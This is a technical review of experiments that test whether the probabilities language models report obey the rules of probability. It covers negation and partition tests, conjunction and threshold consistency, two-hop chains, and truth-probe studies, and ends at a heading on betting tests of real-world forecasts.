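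Brandenburger and colleagues also prove that this kind of disagreement is impossible if the two could tell each other about their certainty, even if they never do. In the example, people who could pool their readings and check E could observe the combination with probability −1/8, but anything observable must have a probability of at least 0. The disagreement result therefore does not justify continued disagreement between two ordinary forecasters, or two AI systems, that can exchange messages.

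### Whether the subject has changed

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that someone who tries to deny a law of classical logic only changes the subject. The same objection applies to someone who tries to deny a law of classical probability.

Specifying what the tickets pay on is one way to test the charge. It succeeds for the drug, because the prices 0.6 and 0.3 are safe only for tickets on reports, and changing the logic doesn't make them safe for tickets on whether the drug works. Anyone who publishes such numbers should state what the numbers measure.

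Patchy is a harder case because there may be no further fact to determine whether a classical ticket pays. A critic has to claim that "red" has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. For the 18 quantum questions, a critic can restore classical logic by splitting each question in two, one for each group in which it appears. But the 36 new claims then describe outcomes of particular measurements, and the critic has given up the idea that a measurement reveals an answer the electrons already had. The test also has limits, because Negri shows that in partial probability a bet on a sentence is no longer equivalent to a bet on the event it describes.

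The charge does not hold for interval probabilities. Both before and after the guard speaks, the prisoner's question is the same, its logic is classical, and the ticket pays if the prisoner is paroled. Dilation and the need to choose between updating rules are real drawbacks of giving up exact probabilities.

### Using the numbers in a classical decision rule

Many programs choose the action with the highest expected value. Let A be the claim that a drug works, and suppose the reported probabilities are P(A) = 0.6 and P(not A) = 0.3. Giving the drug is worth 10 if it works and −16 if it doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. A program that receives only P(A) assumes P(not A) = 0.4, calculates 6 − 6.4 = −0.4, and withholds the drug. A program that uses both reported numbers calculates 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 and prescribes it.

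The second program also loses a basic property of expected value, which is that adding 100 to the value of every outcome shouldn't change the choice. After the addition, prescribing scores 0.6 × 110 + 0.3 × 84 = 91.2, while doing nothing is certain to yield 100, so the program now withholds the drug. This happens because the weights for prescribing sum to 0.9, so its score rises by only 90, while the score for doing nothing rises by the full 100.

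Williams shows that Richard Jeffrey's standard decision rule still holds in non-classical settings if its cases form a partition, meaning that their truth values sum to 1 in every state. The four kinds of evidence about the drug meet this condition. However, a patient's health depends on whether the drug works, not on which reports exist, so the program still needs a model of the laboratories.

Reducing an interval to one number can bring back the sure loss that the interval avoided. If the first prisoner reports the midpoint of 0 to 1/2, the reported chance of parole falls from 1/3 to 1/4 whatever the guard says. An opponent can sell the prisoner a ticket that pays $1 on parole for about $0.33, buy it back for $0.25, and gain about $0.08.

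## Experiments on negation, partitions and nested claims

To test a real system for coherence, one can ask it about linked claims in separate conversations and check whether the answers fit together. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4 and three weaker models, using 24 pairs of events. For one pair, they asked how likely a random day in England in 2025 was to be rainy, cold, both, or either. They then combined the answers into sums that equal zero for any coherent system, such as

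P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

and

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

When people answer such questions, sums with equal numbers of plus and minus signs, like the first, average close to zero. Sums with one extra plus sign, like the second, are too high, and sums with two extra are about twice as far off. All four models showed the same pattern. The larger models in each family came closer to zero, but none was coherent.

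### A pull towards one half

The pattern has a simple explanation if something pulls every answer towards 0.5. In the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment, a person imagines N cases, counts how many fit the claim, and blends the count with a prior of strength β that favours neither yes nor no. If the underlying credence is θ, the average answer is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

Credences of 0.6 in snow, 0.1 in a late bus without snow, and 0.7 in snow or a late bus are coherent. With N = 10 and β = 1, the average answers are 0.583, 0.167 and 0.667, so the second sum above is 0.083 instead of 0. Each average includes the same constant, 1/12, and the sum adds two of the averages and subtracts the third, which leaves one 1/12 uncancelled.

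The main rival theory also assumes that people judge probabilities from samples, but it adds noise. If a person misreads each sample with probability d, the average answer is (1 − 2d)θ + d, which has the same form as the Bayesian Sampler's formula. Zhu and Griffiths could not separate the two theories with their data. They favour the Bayesian Sampler because they conjecture that learning to predict text resembles inferring the hidden causes behind it. The Bayesian Sampler also predicts that repeated answers to one question vary most when they average about 0.5, and the models' answers followed this pattern.

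The Bayesian Sampler can produce a conjunction error even when the underlying credences are coherent, if people draw fewer samples for compound claims. Suppose the credences are 0.10 in A and 0.08 in "A and B". Ten samples for A give an average answer of 0.17, and four samples for "A and B" give 0.22. For a claim and its negation, the pulls toward 0.5 cancel, so the two answers sum to 1 on average. The answers for three exclusive claims that cover every case should sum to more than 1.

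### Ten questions about each item

In September 2026, Li and colleagues published a more thorough test, with 160 items that each have exactly one of three labels. For 100 items, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither. For the other 60, it is to decide whether passages from a medical paper support a yes, no or maybe answer to its research question. Li and colleagues asked ten questions about each item. For each label, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. In the tenth question, they asked which label applies. They stated in every question that exactly one of the three labels applies, so the relations among the answers follow from the wording alone.

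They sent each question separately to Jev, which outputs probabilities directly, and to Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with its reasoning mode switched off. For Qwen, they recorded the probability that the first token of the answer was "yes". For the questions about a label and its negation, they also recorded a probability stated in the reply. The table covers the 480 pairs of a label and its negation.

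| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average of the sum minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both claims above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both claims below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

The arbitrage profit on a pair is half the distance between the pair's sum and 1, so it averages about 0.03 against Jev and 0.15 against Qwen's first-token probabilities. Qwen's stated probabilities are incoherent less often than Jev's, but by a much larger margin when they are.

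Such differences could have several causes other than incoherence. Jev's answer to the same question varies slightly between requests, which alone would stop many pairs from summing to exactly 1. Li and colleagues therefore asked Jev every question twice, and calculated that a coherent system with this much noise would show an average error of 0.013, a fifth of Jev's.

On the 253 pairs where Jev and Qwen gave similar probabilities to the label, Jev's error was 0.028 and Qwen's first-token error was 0.257, so the gap was as wide as before. Comparing only these pairs controls for confidence, which might make a system look more coherent because answers near 0 and 1 leave less room for error.

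A third possible cause was double negation. "The label is not contradiction" is close to a double negative, and a model might misread it. Leaving out the two labels that express falsity lowered Jev's error to 0.057 but raised Qwen's first-token error to 0.385. Qwen did worst on entailment, one of the plainest labels. Its first-token probabilities averaged 0.11 for entailment and 0.42 for its negation, a sum of only 0.53. The word "not" can't be the whole problem either, because Qwen's first-token probabilities were even further below the coherent average for "the label is Y or Z" than for "the label is not X".

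The study has no control for paraphrase. "Not X" and "Y or Z" mean the same thing here, but Jev's answers to them differ by 0.060 on average, about as much as its negation error. Some of the negation error may therefore come from sensitivity to any change in wording.

Jev's errors are larger when its probability for the label is near one half. They average 0.142 when that probability is within 0.2 of one half, and 0.018 when it is at least 0.4 away. Qwen's first-token errors hardly shrink with confidence and still average 0.272 in the most confident group. Uncertainty about the label is therefore an unlikely cause of Qwen's errors, which suggests a problem in how the readout handles questions about the other labels.

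### Three labels that sum to 1.14

Li and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Psychologists have long found something similar in people, who tend to give a claim and its negation probabilities that sum to about 1, but give three or more exclusive possibilities probabilities that sum to more than 1. They call this subadditivity, because the probability given to the whole is less than the sum of those given to its parts. Qwen's first-token probabilities show the reverse, with an average sum of 0.71.

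Jev's good score on negation and its poor score on partitions largely reflect one bias. If exactly one of three labels applies, a coherent system's probabilities for them must average 1/3. Jev's average 0.380, which is 0.047 too high. This excess counts once in the sum for a negation pair and three times in the sum for a partition, which gives the partition's total excess of 0.14.

These results also test the idea that answers are pulled towards one half. A pull strong enough to produce the sum of 1.14 would put the average for the other two labels together about 0.047 below the coherent 2/3. Jev's average is 0.043 below 2/3 for the wording "Y or Z", close to the prediction, but 0.007 above 2/3 for "not X". The Bayesian Sampler with a pull this strong would also never produce an answer below 0.14, while some of Jev's are as low as 0.01. So the theory describes some of the averages but can't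 explain how Jev arrives at individual answers.

Support theory, the psychological account of subadditivity, predicts that people judge an event more probable when its description lists its parts. Both systems do the opposite, giving "Y or Z" a lower probability than "not X", by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen.

Jev's probabilities for the choice question "which label applies?" always sum to 1, but they differ from its yes/no probabilities for the same three labels by 0.091 on average. Dividing the yes/no probabilities by their sum doesn't close this gap; the average difference is then 0.096. The two formats seem to carry different information, so a program that needs a distribution over exclusive options should ask the choice question and not mix the two.

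### Broad and narrow labels

A program can also reach a decision in stages, first choosing a broad category and then a narrower one. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) compared choosing in stages with choosing the narrow category directly, for Jev and for Laya, a small open model that also outputs probabilities. Joy used 2,500 short texts from three datasets. In one dataset, 150 kinds of customer request fall into ten domains, such as banking. Joy asked each model for the domain, for the kind of request, and for the kind of request assuming each domain in turn.

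By the law of total probability, a domain's probability should equal the sum of the probabilities of its requests. Joy measured the mismatch by calculating how much probability would have to move between domains to make the domain probabilities match these sums. Across the three datasets, this amount averaged between 0.22 and 0.35 for Jev and between 0.42 and 0.69 for Laya. Jev's answers differed far less when the same question was repeated.

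Both models gave inconsistent answers, but the inconsistency affected their accuracy in opposite directions. For customer requests, Jev picked the right label 91.0% of the time when asked directly, but 68.1% when Joy multiplied each domain's probability by the request's probability within that domain. The same change raised Laya's accuracy from 23.1% to 44.4%. A developer who saw only the mismatch could not have known which method was more accurate.

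Some of these mismatches may not be incoherent. For a customer who wanted help paying an electricity bill, Jev gave "pay bill" a probability of 1.00 when asked directly. When asked for the domain, it favoured "utility" and gave "banking" 0. The dataset puts bill payments under banking, so the staged route gave the correct label a probability of 0 and selected "calculator". But the domain question listed only the domains' names, and a system can sort requests differently from the dataset, treating an electricity bill as a utility matter, without contradicting itself. Li and colleagues' test is stronger evidence of incoherence because each of its questions spells out the partition.

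Reordering the options also changed Laya's direct choice in 62% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, and Jev's in 6% to 20%. Laya's two routes would therefore often disagree even if the hierarchy made no difference.

### Conjunctions and growing evidence

In the best-known demonstration of the conjunction fallacy, people read a description of Linda that fits the stereotype of a feminist. They then judge it more likely that she is both a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 often made such errors and GPT-4 made fewer.

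Newer models rarely make these errors. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested five models on conjunctions and on scenarios in which the evidence for an outcome grows over four steps. The table gives the share of English tests that each model failed.

| Model | Conjunction above one of its parts | Evidence order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33% |
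| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 28% |

Tests of three of these models in nine other languages gave similar results. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training after the initial text-prediction stage corrects errors on one-step rules more easily than inconsistency over a series of steps.

They count both kinds of failure as violations of probability axioms, but only the first kind violates an axiom. Suppose a model gives a student who has done ten practice exams a lower chance of passing than a student who has done five. That judgment is odd, but no axiom forbids it and it doesn't allow a Dutch book. If neighbouring steps barely differ, random variation in the answers would also put many of them in the wrong order. The 30% figure is a reason to distrust how these models weigh evidence, but it is weaker evidence about their coherence.

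Cho and Koshiyama also asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure in 60 everyday scenarios, such as a student taking an exam. For 14 models, the two probabilities summed to more than 100% on average, by 4 to 17 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average sum was 5 and 8 points below 100%, respectively. Cho and Koshiyama call the 14 models optimistic and the other two pessimistic. However, swapping the two probabilities doesn't change their sum, so the sum can't show whether a model favors good outcomes. GPT-5.4-mini's sum, for example, averaged 13 points over 100%, but its averages for success and failure were nearly equal, at about 57% and 56%.

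The errors vanished when the scenario stated the relevant probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%. They seem to arise when a model has to make its own estimate. Their direction depends partly on training. In four Llama models, the version trained for chat gave sums 15 to 41 points higher than the version trained only on text, but in five Qwen models it gave sums 6 to 16 points lower.

### GPT-5 and human judges

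Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, psychologists asked Americans how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win certain states and combinations of states. Imannezhad and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5, telling it to answer as 553 of these people, matched by age, gender, education and region. The Americans' answers broke the probability rules for "and", "or" and complementary events, whereas GPT-5's probabilities for complementary events summed to almost exactly 1.

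GPT-5 made only single errors on "and" and "or". In a single conjunction error, "A and B" is given a higher probability than one of its parts, and in a double error it is given a higher probability than both. People make both kinds. Imannezhad and colleagues point out that early quantum models of judgment, in which people consider the likelier event first, allow single errors but rule out double ones.

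This is weak support for a quantum account, because any fairly accurate judge will make mostly single errors. If two events have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 and their conjunction has 0.29, overestimating the conjunction by 0.02 produces a single error, while a double error requires overestimating it by more than 0.61. The election was also long over when OpenAI trained GPT-5, so the task may have been easier for the model than for people who answered before the vote.

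The difference in tasks may explain why GPT-5's result was near-perfect while its successor, GPT-5.4, gave probabilities for success and failure that summed to 110% in Cho and Koshiyama's test. Text about a presidential race is full of explicit odds for each state, but nobody publishes odds on whether an unnamed person will keep up an exercise routine.

### Separate chats and a single conversation

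Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of questions about future events. Ten sets paired a question with its negation, ten asked about six nested thresholds, and ten described one event in two ways. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the following answers:

| Test | First claim | Second claim |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan by a set date: 35% | It does not: 88% |
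| Nested thresholds | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass: 60% | Russia controls at least 75% of it: 80% |
| Two descriptions | At least 1,000 deaths in an India–Pakistan conflict: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

When Filbry and colleagues asked the questions in separate chats, more than half of the sets contained a violation for almost every combination of model and test. When they asked the same questions one after another in a single conversation, violations fell to 10% of sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They conclude that these models can apply the rules but don't keep stable credences from one chat to the next. Smolin and Wilder's finding that different lines of reasoning lead the same model to different probabilities supports this conclusion.

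The rate for separate chats probably overstates the problem. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a violation, and they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so even a perfect paraphrase would fail fairly often. They also made no noise estimate like the one Li and colleagues made for Jev. One pair of descriptions covers whether courts will "block" a set of postal voting rules and whether they will "strike down" the rules. A court can block rules temporarily without striking them down, so the 70% and 60% that Qwen2.5 gave are coherent. But noise of a few points can't explain answers as far apart as 60% and 80%.

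The single conversation is an easier test, because a model that has just answered 35% has that number in its context and can subtract it from 100%. Putting the questions together did not help Jev, whose negation error was 0.064 whether Li and colleagues sent the ten questions separately or in one request. Jev's design is not public, so it is unclear whether its answer to one question can depend on its answers to the others.

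The Donbass answers break the same rule as a conjunction error, since controlling 75% of a region implies controlling 70% of it. Yet three of the five models in Cho and Koshiyama's English test never broke the conjunction rule. This may be because a question about "A and B" mentions A, which prompts a model to start from A's probability and lower it, whereas a question about 75% doesn't mention 70%. The tests also used different models, and six thresholds give a model many chances to rate a higher threshold as more likely than a lower one.

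Of the rules tested with separate questions, current models come closest to satisfying the conjunction rule. They satisfy the negation rule when the scenario supplies the probability, and GPT-5 nearly satisfies it for election results, but most other models miss it by several points. Neither Jev nor Qwen3.8-27B passes the partition test. None of these studies includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may do better.

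### Locating the fault

A contradiction puts a lower limit on a system's error even when nobody knows the truth. Gemini's two probabilities for the blockade, 35% and 88%, should sum to 100% but sum to 123%, so whatever the right probability was, the two answers were off by at least 23 percentage points in total. The sum doesn't show how much of the error is in each answer.

It also does not show whether the credences or the readout are at fault, as Matta and colleagues noted. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies psychologists' distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, the observed behaviour. A model may have an ability but fail a test of it because of how the tester phrased the query or scored the answer.

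On the same pairs, Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities sum to too little and its stated probabilities sum to too much. No single set of credences could produce both results, so at least one readout misreports whatever credences the model has. This does not show that coherent credences underlie either readout. The Bayesian Sampler and the noise theory both assume a coherent θ behind the answers, but a model that answered 0.5 to everything would produce the same pattern in Zhu and Griffiths' sums.

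A passing result can be as ambiguous as a failing one. On Li and colleagues' items, a system that always gave 1/3 to each label and 2/3 to the other two together would satisfy every identity, but its probabilities would contain no information about any item. Jev's probabilities do contain such information, since the label it rated most probable was the reference answer for 63.8% of the items.

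## Experiments on chains with an intermediate claim

In the experiments so far, each question named all the claims it involved. But an answer often depends on a further claim that nobody has settled. For example, anyone estimating the probability that a textile plant will close may also have to judge how far to trust a newspaper that denies it. Potash tested whether seven current models make such judgments coherently, as designs like Scientist AI would need them to.

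### Asking for the whole and the parts separately

In one of Potash's items, three sources report on whether a plant will close by the end of the year. Each source is either careful (right 85% of the time) or careless (right 55% of the time). The item also shows the model how often a source's earlier reports were correct. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open.

Let X be "the plant closes" and z be "the Gazette is careful". Potash asked for P(X), P(z), P(not z), P(X given z) and P(X given not z) in five separate conversations, so no answer could influence another. The correct values satisfy the law of total probability:

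P(X) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The closure is less likely if the Gazette is careful, because its denial then counts for more.

Suppose a model gets the four parts right but answers 0.35 when asked directly about the closure. Potash measures the mismatch in log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. The residual is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the sum, here −0.619 − (−0.814) = 0.195. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, each 0.1 of residual is roughly 2.5 percentage points.

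An opponent could win the plain difference, $0.043, from the model. The opponent sells the model a $1 ticket on the closure for $0.35. The opponent then buys two $1 tickets on the closure from the model, one for $0.114 with a refund if the Gazette is careless, and one for $0.374 with a refund if it is careful. The opponent also spends $0.193 on a ticket that pays $0.26 if the Gazette is careless. Whether the Gazette is careful or careless, these purchases cost $0.307 after the refund and any $0.26 payout. They pay $1 if the plant closes, which covers the ticket the opponent sold, so the opponent keeps $0.043 whether or not it closes.

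Other items concern faulty machines and batteries, and the largest group consists of conjunctions. To make the conjunctions, Potash took claims from a fact-checking dataset called HoVer, had a model split each into sub-claims, and replaced the real names with invented ones so that nobody could answer from memory. One item says that a publisher has its headquarters in a certain building, that it publishes a certain author, and that the author writes about the Cold War and similar subjects. The whole claim, X, can't be true unless the middle sub-claim, z, is true, so the law reduces to P(X) = P(z) × P(X given z), or about 0.487 × 0.939 = 0.46. Most types of item come in two versions, one that states every probability as a number and one that uses only words such as "usually".

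### Unstable answers and inconsistent judgments

A model whose answers vary at random will break the law even if its answers are coherent on average. Potash therefore asked some items in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Asking several times and averaging the answers would fix the problem for an item with residuals of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, which average zero, but not for one with residuals of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

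To separate the two over many items, Potash first calculates the variance of each item's three residuals and averages it over the items. This is the noise variance, σ². Averaging three residuals still leaves a third of the noise variance, so the persistent residual is

√(mean of the squared item averages − σ²/3).

| Model | Mean size of residual | Persistent residual | Rewording noise (σ) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
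|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 deviate from the law by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Both are clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku. DeepSeek is almost exact on most items but far off on a few, which is why its persistent residual, a root-mean-square figure, exceeds its mean deviation.

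Potash contrasts Gemini with GLM, which has the same mean residual but a much smaller persistent one. Gemini's 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.40 and GLM's from 0 to 0.25, so the data show persistent incoherence in Gemini but don't show that GLM has less. The three wordings are also very similar, so a residual that persists across them might still shrink if someone rewrote the whole question.

### Where the models go wrong

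All seven models did well when the question stated every probability and so was in effect a calculation. Their mean residuals on the machines and the news sources were then at most 0.055. Their probabilities for the possible values of z also typically summed to within about 0.02 of 1. Jev and Qwen3.8-27B failed a similar check on Li and colleagues' three labels, but neither reasoned in text before answering.

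| Items | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine faults, described in words | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| News sources, described in words | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Conjunctions, probabilities stated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Conjunctions, described in words | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The machine faults show that vague words alone cause little trouble. The largest failures occur when a model has to both turn words into numbers and combine several linked sub-claims. Haiku's average of 0.80 is equivalent to the difference between 50% and 69%.

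This is consistent with Cho and Koshiyama's finding that recent models rarely rate a conjunction above one of its parts. The rule against doing so sets only an upper limit, so a model can obey it and still miss the exact value, P(z) × P(X given z). The models also err in different directions. Haiku's direct answers averaged 0.22 higher than its own parts implied when the conjunctions came with stated probabilities, while Gemini's averaged 0.32 lower when they came in words. Even within one model, the errors vary so much from item to item that no fixed correction would remove them.

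DeepSeek made a different kind of mistake about 300 batteries from two production lines. Of the batteries that technicians charged slowly, 67.35% kept most of their capacity, but technicians had used slow charging mainly on the older line, whose batteries did better with it. The question was what would happen if someone charged a randomly chosen battery slowly. That requires weighting each line by its share of all the batteries:

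0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605.

DeepSeek got every part of this sum right when asked about each separately, but answered 0.6735 to the main question, a residual of 0.30. GLM made the same mistake on the question about fast charging. The models' other answers to the battery items were almost perfect.

Answers with longer reasoning were not more coherent. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, but they differ from the others in many other ways. It is fairer to compare one model's answers to three wordings of the same question, and the answers to the wording that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent. Potash did not make any model reason for longer, so an experiment that did might find an effect.

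### Large residuals as a warning

Because Potash generated the items from known probabilities, each answer can also be compared with the truth. In every model, answers with larger residuals tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Answers with residuals above 0.5 had two to five times the error of answers with residuals of 0.1 or less.

Arithmetic explains some of this, since a direct answer and a sum that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Difficulty probably explains some of the rest, since a hard item can make a model both less accurate and less consistent. A user who only wants to decide which answers to distrust doesn't need to know the cause.

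The residual doesn't show whether the direct answer or the sum is more accurate. When the residual was large, the sum was closer to the truth in 64% of Gemini's cases but only 28% of Haiku's. Coherence is also a poor guide to which model is more accurate. GLM's mean residual is more than twice that of Opus, but its direct answers are only slightly less accurate, with an average error of 0.41 in log-odds compared with 0.38 for Opus.

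### Two-hop questions and confidence near 1

Matta and colleagues studied chains in which the model has to supply the intermediate answer itself. For example, answering "Where was the director of Fight Club born?" takes two steps, or hops, first naming David Fincher and then Denver. They took such questions from the MuSiQue dataset and compared a model's confidence in its answer to the whole question with the product of two other confidences. One was its confidence in the correct first answer, and the other was its confidence in the second answer when the question supplied the first.

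Their main model was a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence in it. The model's confidence on the whole question differed from the product of its confidences on the two hops by 0.257 on average. In 31% of cases, the model was more confident about the whole question than about the second hop alone, although the second hop is easier when the first answer is given.

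The same model looked much more coherent when Matta and colleagues asked it to state its confidence. The average gap fell to 0.060, but only because the model nearly always stated a number close to 1. If all three numbers are at least 0.95, the product of any two is at least 0.90, so the gap can't exceed 0.10 whatever the questions are. Matta and colleagues exposed the problem by adding up the stated confidences for all the different answers the model gave to one question. Only one of these answers can be right, so the total should be at most 1, but on average it was about 6.

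A readout based on the probability of the token "True" also clustered at the extremes, but its gap was 0.268. Extreme numbers hide incoherence in this test only when they are all at the same end of the scale. A tester should therefore check how much a readout's numbers vary before concluding that it is coherent.

The figures from sampling have a weakness too, because a coherent model can fail both tests. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to Christopher Nolan having directed Fight Club and 0.3 to Fincher. It is certain that Nolan was born in London, and it considers Denver and Chicago equally likely for Fincher. If asked where the director of Fight Club was born, it should then answer "London" with confidence 0.7. Once it is told that the director was Fincher, its confidence in its best answer drops to 0.5, which counts as a violation. The product is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, for a gap of 0.55. This gap arises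 because the product covers only the correct first answer, Fincher, while the model's confidence in "London" comes from Nolan. Potash's test avoids this problem because its sum includes every possible value of z.

Chance also causes false alarms. With 16 samples, the estimate of a true share of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.12, so if a model is equally confident about both questions, the whole question will often get the higher estimate by chance. Matta and colleagues reply that taking more samples made violations larger, but they measured this on a different test, which compares paraphrases of one question. The 31% is therefore weaker evidence of incoherence than Potash's persistent residuals.

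Adding "Let's think step by step" to a small Llama model's prompt cut its gap from 0.244 to 0.144. All of Potash's models already reason before they answer, so reasoning may help a model that otherwise does none, even if extra reasoning does little for models that already reason.

### Belief stability

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad reached a more reassuring result in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They tested which of a model's beliefs persist given other claims the model does not reject. The stability of a belief P is the share of those claims x for which the probability of P given x stays above a threshold for belief. In 12 open models, average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of drugs and 0.74 for the meanings of words.

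Stability also seems related to how models respond to doubt. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of equal probability and had a user repeatedly express doubt. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, but the difference was statistically clear in only 11.

The probabilities came from probes instead of the models' answers. One probe reads a model's activations for a single statement and gives probabilities that it is true, false or neither. The "neither" examples are about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk. A separate probe does the same for sentences of the form "Given x, P". Its training labels follow a three-valued truth table in which the conditional is neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise has the same value as P. For "if it snows, the bus is late", the table gives probabilities of 0.4 for true, 0.2 for false and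 0.4 for neither.

The three sets of probabilities, for P, x and the conditional, are coherent if one distribution over the nine combinations of truth values for P and x produces them all. Suppose the probes give these invented numbers:

| | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| x | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Given x, P | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The conditional is false only when P is false, so its probability of being false (0.04) should be no higher than P's (0.02). It is neither true nor false only when P is neither or x is false, so its probability of being neither (0.06) should be at most 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Both probabilities exceed their limits, but the nearest coherent numbers differ from the original ones by less than one percentage point on average.

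Dies and colleagues found many cases like this. For every model and topic, at most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent. But the typical adjustment, measured as a root-mean-square average over the nine numbers, was only 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for word meanings.

These results conflict with Potash's less than they seem to. Potash's best models also come within two percentage points of coherence on average. The two scales make other differences look larger than they are, because moving a credence from 0.95 to 0.90 changes it by 0.05 in probability but leaves a residual of 0.75 in log-odds. Dies and colleagues also mostly paired unrelated facts, such as the locations of two cities, where supposing one is true should hardly affect the other, whereas Potash's items included z because it mattered to X.

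The probes may also make the models look more coherent than they are. Their training labels follow the truth table, so a probe that predicted every label with certainty would produce coherent numbers even if the model's own judgments were incoherent. The small adjustment for cities, the most clear-cut topic, could partly reflect the same effect as the confidences near 1 in Matta and colleagues' test. A simpler type of probe generally needed larger adjustments on the same models. Dies and colleagues also tested each pair separately, which can't show whether all of a model's beliefs fit together.

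Dies and colleagues also tried a second method that starts from conjunctions. When they changed "x and P" to "P and x" and trained a new probe, the estimated probabilities changed, although the two sentences mean the same thing. They attribute this to the probe's sensitivity to word order and do not treat it as evidence that the model's beliefs depend on order.

### Truth probes on compound claims

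A probe trained only on simple statements is a better test of what a model computes by itself, because its training included no labelled examples of "and" or "or". In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probes scored above 0.5 on both kinds of compound, but did noticeably worse on disjunctions in three of the six topics.

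Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, likewise found that probes trained on simple and negated statements also work on conjunctions and disjunctions. In the same Llama model, the signal for these compound statements was clearest two layers deeper than for simple ones, which may mean the model needs extra steps to process the "and" or "or".

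Whether a probe works can depend on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". By the fourth of the model's 32 layers, the probes classified such statements almost perfectly, but they labeled true negated statements false and false ones true. In later layers, the same kind of probe worked on negations and on conjunctions of two facts.

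It failed when the model had to keep count. One task was to judge whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on this task, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the answer, but in a form that the first probe did not detect. Similarly, probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two or three. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

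Even a perfect score in these experiments would not show that a probe's probabilities are coherent. A probe could give two true claims 0.8 and 0.7, their conjunction 0.95, and every false claim less than 0.5. It would rank every true claim above every false one but still violate the Fréchet bounds.

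## Betting tests of forecasts about real events

Coherence tests don't require known outcomes, so they suit forecasts about future events. They have become more useful because there may soon be no better forecasters to compare AI systems against. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by July 2026 several AI systems were probably as accurate as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The comparison is approximate because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them.

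### Ten checks and a market maker

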